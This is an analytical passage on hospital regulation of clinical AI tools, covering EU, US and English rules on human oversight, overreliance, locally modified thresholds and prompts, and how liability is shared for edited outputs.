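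In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the requirements to display details of predictive tools. A hospital that relies on these requirements should check whether they still apply and, to be safe, require the same information in its contract with the developer. Knowing a tool's limits helps a hospital choose which outputs to review, but it doesn't show whether clinicians allow for those limits.

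The most direct advice to US hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits many of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Their September 2025 guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, train staff, monitor tools once they are in use, and report AI-related safety events confidentially. A hospital could address reliance on AI in all four. But the guidance is voluntary, and its monitoring recommendations mostly concern the tool's performance.

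### Is a human reviewer enough?

These rules all depend on a clinician being able to reject a wrong output. This is reasonable because a clinician can examine the patient, notice facts the software never received and recognise mistakes that a person wouldn't make. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI and human readers was more sensitive than the usual reading by two radiologists, so a human reviewer and a tool can work well together.

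A reviewer's presence doesn't guarantee an independent check. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful oversight needs competence and "epistemic independence", roughly the ability to reach and defend one's own judgement. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test this, but it identifies what a hospital should check. Article 26 names two of the same conditions, competence and authority.

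The article doesn't mention time, although "necessary support" could include it. Suppose accepting a tool's output takes 5 seconds and checking the image properly takes 60. If a department allows an average of 20 seconds per image, a radiologist can properly check at most 27% of them. The hospital's records would still show a human reviewer for every image. A hospital can find this problem by comparing its staffing with the time a proper check takes, without studying reliance.

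Competence is harder to establish, because a certificate from an AI course doesn't show that a trainee can recognise the tool's mistakes. Authority can be weaker in practice than on paper. About a third of the radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software. Managers can also discourage disagreement without forbidding it, as when Penda Health ranked officers by their unresolved red alerts.

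Even meeting all three conditions may not be enough. The NHS readers in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues were experienced and free to disagree with the tool, yet they caught far fewer of the cancers the tool missed than they had when reading without it. Even if the order of the readings explains part of that drop, a hospital can't safely assume that clinicians will catch a tool's errors as often as their performance without it suggests.

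Human reviewers are a useful safeguard, but they also make mistakes, and can make more of them when the tool is wrong. Clinicians need time, competence and authority to check the tool's output properly, but having all three isn't evidence that they catch its errors.

### Duties and gaps

The table is current as of October 2026. None of the instruments listed requires a hospital to test how clinicians perform after it withdraws a tool.

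| Instrument | Who has the duty, and when | Binding? | What it covers | Main gap for overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developer, before release | Yes, from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for devices | Design that lets users notice and resist automation bias | No required proof that clinicians catch errors |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deploying organisation, from introduction onwards | Yes, from the same dates | Competent overseers, monitoring and logs | Monitoring can stop at the tool's performance; many older tools exempt |
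| AI Act, Article 72 | Developer, after release | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | Mainly the tool's performance | Template for the monitoring plan is voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Developer and deploying organisation, throughout use | Yes, now | Staff knowledge | No required level of knowledge or test of behaviour |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer, before and after release | Yes, now | The device, plus use errors linked to its design | Gradual loss of checking may not count as an incident |
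| ISO 14971 and IEC 62366-1 | Manufacturer, mainly before release | No, but widely used to show compliance | Predictable human behaviour and use errors | Small tests with new users can't show complacency |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Developer, before release | No | Whether users can review the basis for advice | Doesn't ask whether they do; no monitoring |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Developer, mainly before release | No | Interface design and use risks, including overreliance | Says little about habits that develop later |
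| US device reporting rule | Manufacturer and hospital, in routine use | Yes, now | Deaths and serious injuries, including those from user error | Excludes software that isn't a device; depends on staff recognising the cause |
| US rules for certified health records | Developer of the records software, at supply and in use | Yes, for certification; partial removal proposed in December 2025 | Information about the tool and some user feedback | Nobody has to analyse how users respond |
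| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Hospital, from introduction onwards | No | Oversight, training, monitoring and event reporting | Concentrates on the tool's performance |

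## Who answers for outputs changed by the hospital or the clinician

Hospitals change a tool's thresholds, prompts and screens, and clinicians rewrite individual outputs before signing them. Most monitoring rules, however, are written for tools used as the developer supplied them. After such changes, the developer's tests may no longer describe the tool in use, and the hospital may not realise that it has taken over some of the developer's duties.

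### Four kinds of local adaptation

Local adaptations differ in how they alter reliance and in how much of the developer's evidence still holds afterwards:

| Kind of change | Example | Possible effect on reliance | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration within the developer's limits | A lower alert threshold | Clinicians dismiss more alerts, including correct ones | Accuracy, if the developer tested the new setting |
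| Change beyond those limits | Retraining, a new prompt, a new patient group | Errors appear where clinicians don't expect them | Very little |
| Change of workflow or display | Output appears before the clinician's own reading | Clinicians defer more, or less, to the same output | The software's accuracy, but not how well clinicians use it |
| Clinician's edit of one output | A corrected summary | Later readers trust the text because a doctor signed it | All of it, but it doesn't describe the edited text |

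A change within the developer's limits can still undo its own benefit. In this invented example, a hospital lowers the threshold of a sepsis alert, and 50 of its 1,000 patients develop sepsis:

| | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 250 |
| Correct alerts | 30 | 40 |
| Correct alerts that nurses act on | 90% | 65% |
| Patients with sepsis helped by an alert | 27 | 26 |
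| Sepsis among patients without an alert | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 10 of 750 (1.3%) |

The lower threshold flags ten more patients with sepsis, but about five in six alerts are now false. If nurses start ignoring more alerts, the hospital may lose the benefit of the change. Overreliance can also grow, because patients without an alert are now less likely to have sepsis, which gives nurses some reason to feel reassured. Nurses who stop making their own checks will miss the ten patients with sepsis whom the tool still doesn't flag. Even if the developer measured the tool's accuracy at both thresholds, it can't assume that nurses respond to both in the same way.

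A hospital goes beyond the developer's limits when it retrains a model, rewrites a prompt that the developer tested as part of the tool, or uses the tool on patients it wasn't meant for. Clinicians' knowledge of the tool's typical mistakes then goes out of date. A radiologist may have learned that a tool confuses old fractures with new ones, but the retrained version misses fractures near the wrist. When a hospital uses the tool on a new patient group, what would have been one clinician's misuse also becomes hospital policy, which staff have less reason to question.

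Hospitals can overlook the effect of a new workflow or display because the software's outputs stay the same. In the mammography experiment with eye tracking, readers seemed to treat a low suspicion score as reassurance. If a hospital hid the scores to simplify the screen, the tool would still mark the same areas, but readers might recall more healthy women and miss fewer cancers in areas with low scores. Monitoring the tool's accuracy would not detect either change.

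When a clinician edits an output, the text that reaches the next reader changes, but the tool doesn't. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues described earlier, some doctors edited drafts but left a dangerous error in. The next reader sees a signed note and may assume that the doctor checked all of it. If the tool later uses that note to write another summary, it may repeat the error as an established part of the patient's history. The developer can't trace the error from its own records unless the hospital keeps both the draft and the signed version.

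### When a European hospital becomes the provider

In the EU, a hospital that changes a tool can take on the legal duties of the developer, which the AI Act calls the "provider". Under Article 25, a deployer "shall be considered to be a provider of a high-risk AI system" if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one that stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. It must then meet the design requirements, including those on human oversight, and put the changed system through a conformity assessment.

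The original developer is then no longer the provider of that particular system. The developer must still give the hospital the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

A change is a substantial modification if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. Choosing a threshold within the range the developer assessed is therefore not one, though retraining a model without the developer's involvement often is.

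Display changes are harder to classify. If a hospital reprograms the screen so that "accept" is the default, it has arguably affected compliance with Article 14's requirement that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, even though the model is the same. If the hospital only tells radiologists to open the tool's result before the image, Article 25 probably doesn't apply because the system itself hasn't changed, though the instruction could increase overreliance just as much.

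Under the rule on changed purposes, a hospital can become the provider of a chatbot whose language model it can't inspect. It might need only a page of instructions to make a general chatbot with no medical purpose suggest diagnoses from patients' notes. If the result is a medical device that needs independent assessment, the hospital becomes its provider.

The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. A hospital planning a change can ask the developer in writing whether the developer's original assessment covered it. Article 25 has the same start dates as Articles 14 and 26, so it doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

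The Medical Device Regulation already transfers duties in a similar way. Anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The regulation makes an exception for adapting a device to an individual patient without changing its purpose, but retraining a model for a whole hospital does not qualify.

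A hospital that modifies a device for its own use may avoid full certification under the rules on in-house devices. It must meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, work under a quality management system, publish a declaration and review experience from clinical use. It also has to justify why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs equally well, and it generally can't transfer the device to another legal entity. The review of clinical experience is a good opportunity to check whether staff catch the modified tool's errors, though the regulation does not specifically require this check.

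A medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if it needs independent assessment, which in-house devices don't. A hospital could therefore argue that a high-risk tool it modifies under the in-house rules is no longer high-risk, unless the Act separately lists the tool's use as high-risk. If that argument succeeds, the modified tool could be subject to lighter AI Act duties than the original.

### US change-control plans

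In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get approval for some changes in advance. As Lee and colleagues explain, the manufacturer specifies which parts of a model will change, how, and what validation evidence is required before it releases the update. For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining of a sepsis model if the new version detects at least 80% of cases in a fixed test set.

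A plan that sets only accuracy targets can let overreliance grow. Suppose the old version of a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians catch 70% of its errors, leaving uncaught errors in 3% of cases. The new version is wrong in only 6% of cases, but its errors are subtler and clinicians catch 40% of them. Uncaught errors rise to 3.6% of cases even though the tool is more accurate. A manufacturer could guard against this by including in its plan a test of how often clinicians catch wrong outputs.

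These plans don't authorise changes that a hospital makes on its own, such as retraining the model. FDA guidance allows plans under which a tool adapts to particular clinical sites, but the manufacturer has to define and control the adaptation. A hospital that wants a version tuned to its own patients can therefore ask the manufacturer to make that change under the manufacturer's plan.

A hospital that changes a decision support tool may count as a "remanufacturer". The FDA uses this term for anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use, and treats them as a manufacturer. It is unclear how far this applies to a hospital that changes software only for its own patients, because the FDA mainly oversees companies that distribute devices and doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. If the original tool was never a device, as with many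 drug alerts, the hospital can usually change it without federal review.

### England's paired standards

In England, the hospital has its own duty to assess risk, whether or not it changes the tool. The standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to manage clinical risks, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. A second standard, DCB0160, applies to the organisation that puts the system into use. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, that organisation must consider how staff will use the technology, make sure that the developer complies with DCB0129, carry out its own clinical risk assessment and provide evidence that it is managing the risks.

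Local changes fall under the hospital's standard, DCB0160. Building Better Healthcare's *Health tech* explains that it requires trusts to assess the risks of customisations and reconfigurations before they go live. This covers more than Article 25, because a trust has to assess a new threshold even if the developer allowed for it. The trust could list "doctor accepts a wrong summary" as a hazard and estimate its likelihood with a small test that uses wrong outputs. If the trust writes only that "the clinician will review the summary", it assumes the review will catch errors without checking that it does.

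According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. Official guidance nevertheless describes them as mandatory. Changes to the underlying law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future standards to require compliance and also to bind IT suppliers.

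NHS England is revising both standards. Between January and July 2025, it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups supported keeping the requirements mandatory and identified important gaps, including the governance of AI. Participants also wanted stronger monitoring after introduction and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England plans to publish a response setting out how it will revise the standards. The 2018 versions remain in use until then.

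### Do any guidelines or standards assign edited outputs?

Singapore's Ministry of Health and Health Sciences Authority published the second version of their AI in Healthcare Guidelines (AIHGle 2.0) on 10 March 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MOH and HSA launch refreshed AI in Healthcare Guidelines* (2026), the guidelines clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users (healthcare professionals).

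These roles suit most local adaptations. The developer would answer for the range of settings it offers, the hospital for the setting it chooses and the doctor for the text they sign. Retraining fits less easily because the hospital is then doing a developer's work. It would make sense to assign responsibility to whoever did that work rather than whoever sold the original product. The guidelines offer practical advice, so they would not settle a dispute over compensation as a liability law could.

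BS 30440, a British standard from 2023, covers a healthcare AI product from inception to monitoring in use. Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues (2023), in *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare*, explain that it has 18 assessment criteria and that hospitals can require their suppliers to obtain certification. The developer "must document evidence for the assessment criteria", which an external auditor then evaluates. In this overview of the standard, they do not say who is responsible for an output that a hospital or clinician later changes.

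Sujan and colleagues also point out that the standard assumes a supplier knows how its model was designed or can find out from the developer. A supplier that builds on a general language model may be unable to explain the model's origin, and could then comply only by designing an "assurance wrapper" around the model. The 2023 standard didn't yet address this. A hospital that writes its own prompt for somebody else's model has the same problem and probably less expertise to solve it.

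ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation, includes a control on allocating responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. It leaves those parties to decide who does what, so a hospital can use it as a reason to put the allocation in its contract, but not to work out what the allocation should be.

Published guidance also gives little role to the clinicians who edit outputs. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating these tools, and none suggested involving clinicians in surveillance after release. A doctor who deletes the same false sentence from summaries every day may be the first to notice a fault in the prompt. If the hospital doesn't collect these corrections, the fault remains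 and each correction protects only one patient.

### A threshold, a prompt and a signature

A hypothetical hospital uses a sepsis alert and a tool that summarises patients' records. In March, it lowers the alert's threshold within the range the developer allows. In April, it rewrites the summary tool's prompt because doctors find the summaries too long. The new prompt leaves out the developer's instruction to copy allergies word for word from the record.

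In May, the tool writes "no known allergies" in the summary for a patient who is allergic to penicillin. A doctor corrects the admission date in the summary, overlooks the false statement and signs it. A colleague relies on the signed summary and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction.

The signing doctor overrelied on the tool, because the allergy was in the record and they could have checked it. The following table shows who has to act under each system, assuming that both tools are medical devices in the EU:

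| | EU | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess the lower threshold | No express duty on the hospital to reassess a setting within the assessed range | No federal duty if the setting is within the authorised range | The trust, under DCB0160 |
| Reassess the new prompt | The hospital, if the change may affect compliance | Unclear if the tool is a device; nobody under device rules if it isn't | The trust, under DCB0160 |
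| Monitor afterwards | The manufacturer, or the hospital if it has taken over that role; the hospital also as deployer from August 2028 | The manufacturer, if the tool is a device; hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries from devices | The manufacturer and the trust, each under its own standard |
| Possible liability for the harm | Doctor or hospital for negligence; whoever counts as the manufacturer for a defective product | Doctor and hospital for negligence; developer for a defective product or inadequate warning | The trust for its own and its employees' negligence; possibly the developer |

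The threshold change is the easiest to overlook. In the EU and the United States, nobody has an express duty to check whether nurses still respond to correct alerts, although the hospital could lose the whole benefit of the new setting if they stop.

The prompt change has more serious legal consequences, but they depend on what the tool is for. If the developer sells the summary tool in the EU only to condense records, it may not be a medical device, in which case the device rules and most of the AI Act's high-risk duties wouldn't apply, even though a false allergy statement can kill. If the hospital also prompted the model to suggest diagnoses, it could turn an unregulated tool into a regulated device. In England, the trust has to assess the new prompt in either case, because DCB0160 isn't limited to medical devices.

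A doctor who signs the edited summary does not become a provider or manufacturer under any of these systems, because the doctor changed a document, not the tool. The doctor answers for the summary under ordinary negligence law and to their professional regulator. A court would ask whether a reasonable doctor would have checked the allergy before signing. The prescribing colleague could face the same question, though relying on another doctor's signed summary is easier to defend.

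If a hospital changes a tool's prompt without testing it and the tool then omits a patient's allergy, the hospital may share the blame. To find out whether the new prompt caused the error, it can run the patient's record through both prompts, say, 20 times each, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the developer's prompt preserves the allergy all 20 times and the hospital's omits it 12 times, the new prompt is the likely cause. If both omit it about equally often, the developer's tool is probably at fault. The hospital can make this comparison only if it has kept the old prompt, the patient's record as it stood at the time of the error, and access to the same version of the model.

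These records will matter more under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as its manufacturer. It isn't clear whether this applies to a hospital that changes a tool only for its own staff. Lee and colleagues note that the directive covers harm from software updates and that poor documentation can increase a manufacturer's risk of liability, which would also be true for a hospital that counts as a manufacturer.

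The directive doesn't cover a doctor's ordinary negligence, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, so patients in different EU countries may still face different rules when a doctor signs a wrong output.

### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

The example concerns a doctor who accepted an error, but doctors may also face legal trouble for rejecting correct advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November Axios article, describes research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University in which mock jurors judged simulated malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

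The jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed than when the AI had also found nothing. After such a disagreement, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Bettelheim doesn't give the percentages for when the two agreed, so readers can't tell from the article how much the disagreement added.

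Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate. This makes sense, because a radiologist who rejects one of a tool's many false alarms looks careless only if jurors think the tool is nearly always right. A hospital that measures how often its tool raises false alarms may therefore help its doctors defend themselves in court and decide which alerts to trust.

The jurors judged simulated cases, while real juries hear expert witnesses and can discuss the evidence for days. Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents exist for how AI might change liability in a field like radiology. In every simulated case, the radiologist was also wrong and the patient suffered serious harm. Patients rarely sue over a false alarm that a doctor correctly rejected, so juries are unlikely to hear about a doctor's many good overrides.

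Legal risk can change doctors' behaviour even when they don't know exactly how large it is, and some of the radiologists surveyed about bleed-detection software already felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. Suppose a tool marks 200 scans, of which 20 show disease. A radiologist using only clinical judgement accepts 18 of the 20 correct marks and 20 of the 180 false ones, an acceptance rate of 19%. If fear of a lawsuit leads the same radiologist to order further tests for half of the marks they would have rejected, the acceptance rate rises to about 60%. One more patient gets a correct diagnosis, and another 80 healthy people have tests they didn't need.

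The radiologist checks every scan as carefully as before and still recognises most of the false marks, but follows them to protect themselves. A hospital that looked only at the log might wrongly conclude that the radiologist had become complacent. Teaching this radiologist about automation bias wouldn't help. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on the disease and on the harm the tests cause. For a rapidly fatal disease, one additional diagnosis might justify them. Bernstein warns that this kind of defensive testing can increase costs and patients' anxiety.

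The same incentive could increase omission errors. If jurors are more lenient when the AI also missed the disease, a radiologist with a faint suspicion about an unmarked scan has less legal reason to pursue it. The mock trials didn't test whether radiologists change their decisions for this reason, so the effect on reliance remains a prediction.

Bettelheim also reports a finding by Bernstein and colleagues that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk. Hospitals do better to reward a documented check than agreement with the AI, because the check might also catch the error. But doctors need time to check, and a rushed entry saying "AI result reviewed" doesn't protect anyone if the doctor never opened the image.

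### Should developers, hospitals and clinicians share liability?

At present, people tend to blame the doctor. Johns Hopkins researchers writing in *JAMA Health Forum*, cited by Bettelheim, noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argued that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls how the technology is used.

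Under shared liability, a court or an agreed scheme would divide the cost of compensation among those who contributed to the harm. In the allergy example, the hospital might pay most of it because it removed a safety instruction without testing the change, and the signing doctor's insurer might pay the rest. The developer might also pay a share if it had encouraged customers to rewrite prompts without warning them that the output could then omit allergies.

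The best argument for sharing liability is that each party can prevent errors the others can't. The doctor can open the allergy record but can't restore the missing instruction. The hospital can test a new prompt and give doctors time to check, and the developer can lock the part of a prompt that handles allergies. If only the doctor pays, the hospital and the developer have less financial reason to do any of this. BCS's *MHRA call for evidence*, a submission to the UK regulator by the professional body for computing, supports clearer liability rules and shared responsibility for surveillance after release. It also recommends that suppliers show, before their products are approved, that they can carry out this surveillance.

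Opponents of dividing responsibility can argue that it encourages everyone to assume somebody else is checking. It can also make claims slower and more expensive, because an injured patient has to work out how a prompt, a screen and a doctor's decision combined to cause the harm. Joint liability would reduce this burden by letting the patient recover the full amount from any one responsible party, which would then have to seek contributions from the others.

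Developers might also respond to shared liability by locking every setting. This would prevent some dangerous prompt changes, but also useful adaptations, such as adjusting a threshold to local patients or hiding an output until the doctor has recorded an opinion. To avoid this, developers could accept liability for changes within an agreed range and leave hospitals liable for changes beyond it. The contract would have to define the range precisely, because a vague term like "reasonable customisation" would leave the parties arguing over its meaning after a patient was harmed.

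Liability could discourage hospitals from looking for overreliance. If a hospital measures how often its doctors follow wrong outputs, a patient's lawyer could use the results against it. A hospital that never looks can claim that it didn't know. Legal protection for confidential safety reviews can make hospitals less afraid to measure overreliance. Courts could also treat the absence of any check after a major local change as evidence of negligence, so that hospitals would no longer be legally safer if they didn't look.

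The American Medical Association called in November 2026 for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure would help doctors decide when to override a tool, and the mock trials suggest it might also help them defend that decision.

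Protecting doctors from all liability would be harder to justify, because it would cover a doctor who signed a summary without reading it as well as one who overrode a tool for good reasons. Protecting only doctors who made a documented and timely check would distinguish between the two and reduce the legal pressure to agree with the tool. A hospital would still have to make such checks possible, and it should answer for the harm if it gave doctors too little time for them.
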